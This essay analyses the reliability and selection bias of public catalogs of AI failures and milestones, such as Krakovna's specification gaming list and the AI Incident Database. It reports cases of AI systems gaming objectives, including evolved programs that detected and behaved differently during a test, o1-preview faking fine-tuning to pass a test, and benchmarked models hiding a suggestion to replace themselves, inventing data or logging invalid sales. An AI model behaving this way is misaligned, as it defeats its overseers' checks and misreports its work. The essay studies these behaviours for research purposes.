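# Reliability and selection bias in crowd-maintained catalogs of AI failures and milestones

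## What the catalogs are and why a list is not a sample

The catalogs discussed here are public lists of artificial intelligence (AI) failures and achievements, and each record in a catalog is an entry. Volunteers and small teams maintain most catalogs, using submissions or articles and papers they come across. Much of what people say about AI failure and progress relies on these lists. Most catalogs cover examples of AI systems exploiting a badly written objective, incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm, or milestones, which are dated claims that an AI system did something for the first time or reached a stated level. A few collect dated forecasts of when AI will reach some capability.

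The standard example of a badly written objective is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use that term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving the outcome its designers wanted.

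Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns an Australian patient who agreed to let an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the medical note, transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added to her record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The evidence is an article by the broadcaster ABC, and a source document like this is known in the database as a report. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact.

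One milestone is the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. An entry needs little more than the date, the system and the claim that no program had beaten a player of that rank in an even match before. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the same match because AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised human experts. They place the move on one spectrum with the tricks of agents that game their tasks, because both are solutions that nobody foresaw and no objective test separates them. Whether an odd solution is recorded as a failure or an achievement therefore depends on somebody's view of what the designers wanted.

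The catalogs also overlap. The boat race appears in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 65*, with OpenAI listed as developer, deployer and harmed party. It might not be accepted today, because Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to generally leave out failures that stay inside testing.

### The main catalogs

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps the best-known list of specification gaming. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the AIID with the repository of AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) uses software instead of a crowd to gather news, and language models to sort it into incidents and hazards, which are events that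 could plausibly lead to an incident. AIM is a useful comparison because it covers much the same subject matter as the AIID but collects it differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts the entries in AIM and the AIID as of spring 2026.

Two older collections serve as examples of milestone and forecast catalogs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, started its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gathered published predictions about when human-level AI would arrive.

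| Catalog | Keeper | What it collects | How entries arrive | Latest size found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming list | Victoria Krakovna | Behaviour that meets the stated objective and misses the intended one | Older lists, merged; contributions from the AI community | About 60 examples in April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Anyone can submit; editors review | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, by the count of Mengesha and colleagues; numbering at 1697 by September |
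| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation | Anyone can submit; reviewers check before publication | 905 incidents on 5 May 2024, by the count of Agarwal and Nene |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | OECD | Incidents and hazards in the news | Automated collection and sorting | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| AI Progress Measurement | EFF | Dated results on tasks such as games and image recognition | Staff and outside contributors copy results from papers | Charts by task, with no single count |
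| AI predictions dataset | MIRI | Published predictions about AI | Researchers search published statements | 257 predictions in 2012, 95 of them with a date for human-level AI |

The figures in the last column are hard to compare. Entry numbers are a poor guide to size: AIAAIC's had reached at least 1449 when Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents, and the AIID retires a number when two entries turn out to describe the same event. Actual counts also differ widely, and none is the number of AI incidents that took place. In spring 2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents, excluding hazards, more than six times the AIID's 1,460. Both catalogs draw largely on news about the same world, and their definitions differ only slightly, so most of the gap must come from how each one collects incidents.

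### Selection bias and inclusion probability

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its AI scribe writes something seriously wrong. It could pick 500 notes at random from the year's 100,000 and have doctors compare each with a recording of the consultation. If 10 of the 500 contain a serious error, the rate across all notes is about 2 percent, give or take a little over one percentage point. The step from 500 notes to 100,000 is legitimate because every note had the same chance of landing in the pile. (Unequal chances would also do, as long as the hospital knew them and could correct for them.)

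Incident 1695 entered the database because the patient noticed the error, a journalist reported her story, somebody submitted the article and an editor accepted it, not because it was randomly sampled. If she had never asked to see her notes, the same error would not have appeared in any catalog. An event's inclusion probability is the chance that an event of its kind ends up in a given catalog. Selection bias is the distortion that results when some kinds of event have a much higher inclusion probability than others.

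Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause and make a record that survives; the record has to reach a person who reports it; the database has to pick up that report; and the event has to fit the database's scope. If 70 percent of events got through each filter, which is a generous guess for most harms, only about 12 percent would get through all six. A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral passes nearly every filter, but the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may go undetected. A few people's habits also affect what gets in. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene's figures, four named submitters accounted for about half of the AIID's incidents, so the database's contents depended heavily on what those four read and searched for.

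Unequal chances of being recorded change the apparent mix of harms as well as the total. Suppose that in one year robotaxis hit 100 pedestrians and lending software wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants. If a catalog records half of the collisions and one in a thousand of the refusals, it gains 50 collisions and 10 refusals. Collisions then make up 83 percent of its entries but 1 percent of the actual harms. Collecting for longer at the same rates would not correct this, because after ten such years the catalog would hold 500 collisions and 100 refusals, and collisions would still make up 83 percent of entries.

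### What a count is made of

A raw count of incidents, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, runs together how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how readily the harm gets reported. Written as a product:

expected entries = exposure × harm rate per exposure × inclusion probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations held, miles driven or consultations transcribed. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per opportunity, so exposure times the harm rate gives the number of events in the world. The inclusion probability is the share of those events that the catalog records. The left side is an expected count because the actual count varies by chance. The product assumes one entry per event, so duplicate entries will raise the actual count above it.

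A catalog can gain more entries each year even if the rate of harm stays the same. In a hypothetical example, doctors use AI scribes in 10 million consultations in year one, and the scribes put a harmful falsehood into the patient's record in one consultation in 10,000. That makes 1,000 events. The catalog includes 2 percent of them, or 20 entries. In year two the scribes are just as reliable, but doctors use them in 16 million consultations, which makes 1,600 events. A well-publicised lawsuit has also made journalists and patients more alert, so the catalog includes 2.5 percent of events, or 40 entries. The number of new entries doubles because exposure grows by a factor of 1.6 and the inclusion rate by a factor of 1.25.

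The catalog could also have 40 entries if scribes had improved. With 30 million consultations, a harm rate down by a third to one in 15,000, and inclusion still at 2 percent, there would be 2,000 events and 40 entries, so a reader couldn't distinguish the two cases from the catalog alone.

The probability that a case is included in a catalog changes with publicity and with what editors are curious about. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about Krakovna's list, mentions a number of new submissions after a spell of attention. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026. The count was 109 in the following three months, according to Atherton, and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of more than a third. But Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election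 had led him to search the local press there and work backwards through older coverage. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without those 15 the rise would be about 22 percent, but that figure is no more reliable, because the batch also includes other older cases that the editors were catching up on, among them a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred.

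### Three claims a catalog might support

A catalog can most easily show that something has happened. One reliable entry is enough to establish that the harm rate is above zero, without any figure for exposure, the harm rate itself or the probability of inclusion. The boat race is strong evidence of this kind because the people who ran the experiment described it themselves; an incident that rests on a single news article is weaker. A long list can also show variety. Krakovna and colleagues use theirs to show the many different ways an agent can game an objective, and for that purpose it does not matter how the examples reached the list.

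The reverse claim, that something has not happened, is much harder to support, because an empty search result is weak evidence unless the inclusion probability is high. Six of the new Kosovo entries are dated 2025, but a reader who searched the AIID in April 2026 would have found none of them.

How common a harm is can mean the number of events or their rate. Dividing the number of catalog entries by the inclusion probability gives an estimate of the number of events. In year one of the scribe example, 20 entries at 2 percent give 1,000 events. Dividing that number by exposure gives the harm rate, which is one in 10,000. Both estimates are only as good as the estimate of the inclusion probability. If the true probability were 0.2 percent instead of 2, there would be ten times as many events. Even when nobody can estimate that probability, the true total is at least the number of distinct,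 genuine events in the catalog.

Krakovna and colleagues write that gaming behaviours "are common", and in the same sentence that they have collected around 60 examples. They may well be right that gaming is common, but the 60 examples are weak evidence for it, since nobody knows how many agents researchers trained in those years without any gaming, or how many cases went unreported. Calculating a rate requires a count of attempts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) calculated one for reward hacking, a closely related term for winning reward without doing the task properly, by running coding agents through a benchmark and measuring how often they cheated. That rate holds for those tasks and agents, not for AI systems in general.

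AI scribes show the same difference between a list and a sample. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, cites a survey of the field by Digital Rights Watch which found that more than 40 percent of Australian doctors now use them. Many patients are therefore exposed to the kind of tool involved in Incident 1695, but one entry cannot show whether the error was rare or routine. Ontario's auditor general checked every approved supplier and, according to Futurism, found that all 20 had produced at least one inaccuracy in procurement testing. This shows how widespread the problem was among suppliers, but not what share of notes it affected.

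We can estimate growth in events from a catalog without knowing what share of them it catches, provided that share stays constant. If a catalog catches 2 percent of events in both years, or 20 percent in both, the ratio of its counts is a fair estimate of the growth in events. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel in a comparison over time. To claim that events are multiplying, we therefore need to know how the inclusion probability changed, or have good reason to think it didn't. To claim that the systems are becoming more dangerous per use, we also need to know how exposure changed.

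The OECD's monitor partly corrects for the general rise in coverage by comparing incidents with the volume of AI news. According to its page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because that share is measured against news articles rather than uses of AI, the harm rate could have risen or fallen.

Krakovna's list had about 60 examples of reward hacking in 2020, while the 2026 forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* describes a compilation of more than three thousand. By then, coding agents were widely used and their users complained about them online, so exposure and inclusion had both risen steeply. On the harm rate itself, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that cheating becomes more sophisticated as models improve, but reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

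## How examples enter lists of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna started her list in April 2018 because examples of AI systems gaming their objectives were scattered across several smaller lists. She merged them into one spreadsheet and added a public form for new cases. In her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she thanks Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan for collecting examples. Branwen, an essayist, kept his examples at the end of a web page about a different kind of failure, and Irpan's examples came from a blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Krakovna also drew on an academic collection of anecdotes, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018).

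The list began with 30 examples. In a later review of the post, Krakovna counted 20 more that had come in through the form and estimated that she had spent about 10 hours on the list. By her account, the people who found and summarised the examples did the hard work, while she put the summaries into a common format, clarified or shortened some, and decided which cases belonged. She spent an average of about 12 minutes per example, which is enough time for those tasks but not for checking how somebody ran an experiment.

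A copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in April 2024 has 62 entries. Its eight columns give each example's title, description, video or image, authors, original source and a link to it, and the person or list that supplied the example, also with a link. According to the credits, 27 of the entries came from earlier collections, including 14 from Lehman and colleagues and ten from Branwen, with the rest from Irpan and Olsson. Four came from anonymous users of the form.

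Only one of the 62 has an original source later than 2019, and only one concerns a language model. In that case, a programming mistake reversed the reward of a text generator, which then learned to write fluent obscenities. A later version of the spreadsheet includes newer systems. In one entry, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes faked the fine-tuning of a model to pass a test. Still, a reader of the 2024 copy could easily conclude that specification gaming mostly happens with simulated robots and in old video games. People still use the list. Forum posts from March and July 2026 link to Krakovna's original post, and her blog page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, still offered the form in March 2026.

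### What a case has to get through

A researcher first has to notice that the system is cheating. In many recorded cases, the score was absurdly good. In an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues published, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The programs were applying so much force that the value overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and some scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that they were tall poles tipping over head first. If the trick had raised the score by only 5 percent, it would have looked like ordinary progress, and Krcah might never have watched the creatures.

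The researcher then has to write up the case. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why most people in their field do not. Surprise is subjective and fits badly into a scientific paper; the odd behaviour is usually a nuisance unrelated to the question under study; and papers by convention report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. So researchers fix the bug and tell the story to colleagues. Some cases reached Krakovna's list anyway because somebody described them outside a paper, in a GitHub issue, a game developer's blog or a YouTube video.

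Next, somebody who knows about the list has to think the case worth sending in, which depends partly on how entertaining it is. Krakovna attributes the list's popularity partly to its being fun to read, along with its standard format and crowdsourcing, and mentions that many people have posted their favourite examples on Twitter. People who come to a list because it is funny are likely to send it more funny examples. In the 2024 copy, 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture, and about 50 involve a game, a robot or a simulated creature that moves about. Anyone can see within seconds what is wrong with a burning boat going in circles, because everybody knows what a boat race is for and the whole failure fits into one short clip. It also helps that nobody got hurt.

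When a system games its objective slightly and only some of the time, in a task whose purpose is debatable, there is no striking behavior to film. Such cases could be far more common than the funny ones and still be nearly absent from the list. Cases that hurt someone are more likely to end up in an incident database, whose editors leave out most laboratory failures.

Krakovna makes the final decision on whether a case is gaming or just a surprising solution. She describes the category as "somewhat vague" but meant for behaviour that is clearly a hack. Several entries are borderline. In one, a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate designs and keeps the best, produced a working circuit that depended on a logic gate connected to nothing. Because the circuit worked, it might count as an ingenious solution. In another, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear through what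 looked like a flaw in the emulator, but according to a note in the entry, the game's designers may have intended it. In a third, computer-controlled opponents in *Elite Dangerous* built overpowered weapons, apparently because of a networking fault, and the entry includes no objective that they were gaming.

Some cases that fit the definition well are missing from the list. It includes an algorithm from Lehman and colleagues' paper that was meant to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms but put all the atoms at the same point in space. In the same anecdote, they describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The 2024 copy of the list has no entry for the lens, or for the programs that got round a limit on processor time by sleeping forever, although it has two other tricks by the same program-repair system. Both missing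 cases had passed every filter up to publication, in a paper that Krakovna drew on heavily. A case that nobody wrote down must be much less likely to be included.

### First-hand accounts and an urban legend

Lehman and colleagues tried to get around the reluctance to publish by asking for stories on the mailing lists of digital evolution, a field in which programs copy, mutate and select candidate designs. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, which gave people a reason to contribute and meant that those who had seen the behaviour put their names to the account.

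The procedure provides good evidence that the events happened, but much weaker evidence of how often such events happen. The call asked for surprises and the organisers then picked what they call the "greatest hits", so the collection leaves out experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the number and diversity of the stories that surprise is common in their field. They may be right, and the testimony of so many experienced practitioners is itself some evidence, but the survey of practitioners they propose would come much closer to measuring the rate.

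Stories that nobody traces to a first-hand source can become very inaccurate. The web page where Branwen kept his examples, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, is mainly about one such story. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classifies every picture correctly, even those held back from training, but then fails on a new batch. Somebody notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had only learned to recognise the weather.

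Branwen collected published tellings of the tank story going back to 1992 and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version they were photographed under cloud. Marvin Minsky left out the weather and blamed the way a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. Tellers who cite a source cite fairly recent retellings such as the Dreyfuses', and the citations go back no further. The Dreyfuses' article, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks*, introduces the episode as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural network approach). Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year in nearly the same words, but omitted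 "the legend of".

The story probably began as a question. In 2013, Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks, where he suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose group was already removing differences in absolute brightness from its images. If this connection is right, the network behind the story probably did not have the flaw. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have countered the rumour.

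People who doubted the story passed it on anyway. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". Branwen thinks it does matter, because a legend is not evidence of how common or serious the problem is, and people who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. One such failure happened in Thomas Dietterich's group, which photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Their classifier turned out to be using the pattern of bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich reported his own group's mistake and could explain how they discovered it.

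Krakovna's list is a clear improvement on folklore because every entry names an original source. One commenter under her post was grateful for this, having previously had to think up examples in conversation without being sure they were real. The list gave the commenter a stock of cases "that I knew had actually happened". That confidence seems justified for most entries, since the source is a paper or a video by the people who built the system. But the entry about a genetic algorithm that worked out image labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive relies on a Hacker News comment. Another entry, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumpers, relies on a tweet from a pseudonymous account and reached the list through a Tumblr blog. Both are plausible first-hand accounts, but neither entry links to any code, footage or data. Readers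 can trace each story to the person who first told it, which nobody has managed for the tank story, but they have to take that person's word for what happened.

### What fifty loopholes show

Krakovna has found the list useful for persuading people that the problem is hard. People who hear of a single case, she writes, tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole. When they see 50 cases, they can more easily see that this approach does not scale, because nobody would have predicted all 50 loopholes, even though each looks obvious in hindsight.

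The cases are a strong argument against the view that gaming comes from one silly kind of mistake. They involve different algorithms, tasks and designers, many of them experts, and some of the loopholes were in physics simulators or hardware rather than in the score. But the number 50 overstates how many independent failures there were. In the 2024 copy, three entries come from Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994, three from one program that plays Nintendo games, and three from one 2018 paper on learning rewards from human feedback.

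Whether closing loopholes one by one would work in practice also depends on how often they occur, which a list of examples doesn't show. Suppose researchers record every loophole that an agent finds and end up with 60 examples. They might have written 60,000 task specifications, one in 1,000 of which contained such a loophole, or only 120, half of which did. Fixing loopholes as they appeared would be a minor chore in the first case and a constant burden in the second.

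Cases where somebody tried the obvious fix are better evidence of difficulty. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. His third attempt, tracking copying rates along each line of descent, worked. The physicists studying carbon atoms also patched their model, but the new result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

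A fix can take more than one step, even on paper. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. They explain that to rule this out, the designer would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. But Lehman and colleagues report plenty of loopholes that closed easily. In one experiment, networks that were supposed to learn which food was poisonous had instead learned that food and poison alternated, and shuffling the order solved the problem. Nobody has counted how often the first fix is enough, and people are more likely to tell stories in which it fails.

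### Measuring a rate instead

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often language models cheated in eight settings that gave them the opportunity, much as the EvilGenie study did for coding agents. Two of the settings are an easy and a hard version of the same coding task.

| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
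|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a software company's customers, then share a link for rating the conversation | Leaving out the link more often with a hostile customer than with a friendly one |
| Data entry | Complete tasks described in text files, one of which is empty | Inventing an answer for the empty file without reporting the problem |
| Email assistant | Mark each email "read" or "ignore" for the user | Hiding a suggestion to replace the email assistant more often than a suggestion to replace a Slack assistant |
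| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of the quota | Reaching the quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard | Solve a programming problem in three attempts, when one of the tests is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after being told that a particular wrong answer scores highest | Choosing that wrong answer |
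| Multiple choice, reward action | Choose between a misaligned action with high reward and an aligned one without it | Choosing the misaligned action |

An anecdote could hardly capture what the customer service setting measures, because a chatbot forgetting to send a rating link to one angry customer proves nothing. The exploit rate is how much more often a model omits the link in hostile conversations than in friendly ones. A model that omits it in 30 percent of hostile conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones gets an exploit rate of 20 percent. Negative differences count as zero, which raises low scores slightly. Over 100 conversations with each kind of customer, a model that omits the link 10 percent of the time with both would score almost 2 percent on average by chance.

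Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The suite is more useful for testing causes, which a list of examples cannot do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available models with versions of the same models that had received further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The exploit rate was higher after the extra training in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress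 in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat.

They also tested the "just close the loophole" reply with two kinds of instruction. Telling models to skip any task they could not do cut the exploit rate in the data entry setting to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for all the others, but the equivalent instruction worked less well in the coding settings. Telling models not to use the particular exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting, but again made less difference in coding.

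The researchers calculated these rates only over situations they had built to offer a way to cheat. In the coding settings, a model cannot pass all the tests without gaming them. A 20 percent exploit rate there would not mean that the model cheats on 20 percent of ordinary programming work, where most tests are presumably correct. An average over eight settings also depends on which eight the researchers chose. Some models occasionally remarked that they might be being evaluated, which could have changed how they behaved.

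A suite like this can also only count exploits that its designers thought of in advance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their instruction not to cheat could be so specific because they already knew the loophole, and that in real use nobody would know every loophole. Nobody writing a test for evolved tic-tac-toe players in 1997 would have thought to check for wins by moves so far away that the opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed. That case is known because students' programs kept crashing in a class competition at the University of Texas, and because Lehman and colleagues later asked for stories.

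## How reports become entries in incident databases

Most entries in the AIID begin when somebody reads a news article and fills in a form. The article behind Incident 1695, about the AI scribe and the psychedelic mushrooms, is an example. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor describe what an editor does with such an article. That version is newer than the entry, so the account below shows how the current rules apply to the article, not what the editors did at the time.

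### From an article to an incident

The submitter gives the article's web address, headline, author and publication date, and pastes in the full text. The form also asks whether the article describes an incident or an "issue", the database's word for a danger that has not yet led to a recorded harm. Software can fetch the text, but editors have to check it against the original. They may remove advertisements and menus but not reword the story, because the copy is kept as evidence.

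An editor then searches for an existing entry about the same event, using the names of the people and companies involved, the place, the product and any unusual phrase. Here "mushrooms" would probably be enough. If the event is already in the database, the article is added to that incident as another report. A lawsuit or a regulator's ruling months later goes there too, while a similar error by the same scribe with another patient may count as a "variant" of the first incident. Atherton, Lam and colleagues noted in *Editor's Story* (2023) that the AIID held more than 2,500 reports when it reached its 500th incident, or about five per incident.

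If the search finds nothing, the editor applies a test with five questions.

| Question | The scribe story | A story that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | One patient's appointment with a urologist | A critic argues that AI scribes are unreliable |
| Is an AI system identifiable? | An AI scribe, even if nobody names the model | A company calls a program "AI" and nothing shows that it is |
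| Did the system help cause the event? | The scribe wrote the false claim | An AI project leaks staff data through ordinary access controls |
| Is there harm or a credible near harm? | A false statement about drug use in a medical record | A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on |
| Is the evidence adequate? | A broadcaster's report | A reposted screenshot that nobody can trace |

Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system, so the system does not have to be the main cause. A urologist who signed the note without reading it would share the blame, but the story would still qualify, because without the AI scribe the claim would probably never have entered the record.

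A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice, editors can record an incident. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually can't, because the built-in safeguard worked.

The harm question leaves the most room for judgement. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to require severe injury, but also not to accept every software defect; the event must have had a consequence that matters beyond the malfunction. Whether an error enters the database can therefore depend on when someone catches it. If the urologist had noticed the scribe's false claim in a draft and deleted it, the mistake would normally stay out of the database, as would an invented legal citation that a lawyer removes before filing. Khoa Lam, one of the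 editors whom Atherton and colleagues profile, says the most important challenge of the job is deciding whether something is an incident, because real cases are sometimes hard to fit to the definitions.

The criteria for inclusion have also changed over time. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes them as adaptive, with rules that editors add as they meet new cases. A search across several years of entries will therefore mix incidents that met different criteria.

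The editor then chooses a baseline report, the source that establishes the new incident. Atherton and McGregor prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by independent reporting, then specialised or local coverage that adds its own facts. A first-hand social media post ranks last and is used only when no other direct evidence exists. If sources are of similar quality, editors choose the earliest that is free to read. A health regulator's finding about the scribe would rank above the broadcaster's article, but a news article is enough to open an entry.

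The incident's date should be the day of the harmful event, which here is probably the day of the appointment. If the harm went on for some time, editors use its first known occurrence. If they can find neither, they can use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then the date of the first public report, and finally the baseline article's publication date. Kate Perkins, another editor, told Atherton and colleagues that finding the first date of harm can take a lot of time. The fallback dates matter when sorting incidents by year, because an incident may be assigned to the wrong year if an article published in January describes an appointment "last year" and editors find no better date.

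Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" where the facts rest on an allegation. Separate fields name the system, its developer, its deployer and those harmed. Editors may not guess, so if the article does not say which company made the scribe, the entry should not name one, even if one supplier dominates the market. After a last check against the source, the incident goes online. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, a post that introduced the database, explains that an incident gets its identification number when somebody first adds it. The scribe incident's number therefore marks its order of arrival and is not a count of incidents.

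### What the rules keep out

Atherton and McGregor list several kinds of material that editors should normally not record as incidents:

- thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios
- general criticism of a product or technology
- benchmark failures, errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing or private drafts
- proofs of concept, in which a researcher shows that an attack would work but nobody comes to harm
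- outages and poor performance that cause only ordinary inconvenience
- stories in which AI is merely a funding goal, a label or the intended use of some data
- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events

Some reports that don't qualify as incidents can still enter the database as issues, which don't add to the number of incidents. A security paper about a weakness in a type of model is one example. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot was offline show that the failure was widespread, but editors only count an outage as an incident if it had a more serious consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care.

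The rule about testing explains why the AIID contains so little of the behaviour on Krakovna's list. A simulated creature that wins a jumping contest by growing tall and falling over does not qualify, because it harms nobody outside the laboratory. Neither does a language model that cheats on a coding benchmark, even if the researchers have a full transcript and can repeat the result. If the same model took the same kind of shortcut at work and wiped a customer's database, one good article would be enough for the case to qualify. Because inclusion depends on consequences, the AIID will contain few cases of specification gaming, however common the behaviour is.

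The rule about aggregate claims means that even a good record of events leaves out, or at least sets aside, some of the best evidence of how common those events are. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, one match was based on an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With hundreds of millions of weekly users, that is several hundred thousand people or more, which is much better evidence of scale than any individual story. But the estimate identifies no specific event, so under the current guide it would normally be classified as an issue rather than an incident.

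In practice the boundary has been loose. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for that year. Six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or trend that a catalog records as if it were one event. Editors accepted these entries before the current guide came out, but Atherton and McGregor still call the exclusions presumptions and allow for exceptions. Anyone counting incidents should therefore check that each entry describes a single harm.

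### The founding search and the people who submit

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant named Sam Yoon collected the first entries, rather than receiving them through a submission form. Yoon took key words from links compiled by Yampolskiy and Olsson (probably Catherine Olsson, who also supplied examples to Krakovna), searched Google for them, and opened anything that looked relevant in the first three pages of results. Yoon also included other incidents that turned up along the way, but left out results that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. Somebody evidently made exceptions, since the boat race is Incident 65.

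This was a sensible way to fill an empty database quickly, but it gave the starting links a lot of influence. A kind of failure missing from those links supplied no key words, and a relevant article on the fourth page of results went unread. The AI Incident Database describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Even that overstates how representative it is, because Yoon saw only the public incidents that surfaced through Google's ranking and two people's bookmarks.

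Since then the database has depended on contributors. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of 40 each, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most submissions are news articles, though contributors also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Correspondence with the contributors indicates that most of them submit articles about incidents that they happen to come across. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages.

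Individual figures vary widely around the average of 40. Agarwal and Nene counted who had submitted the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Daniel Atherton had submitted 149, Khoa Lam 93, and anonymous submitters 96 in total. The chance that the same person submitted two incidents picked at random is at least 8 percent, or about one in 12, calculated by adding up the squares of the named submitters' shares. More than a hundred people have contributed, but 12 equally active people would produce the same figure.

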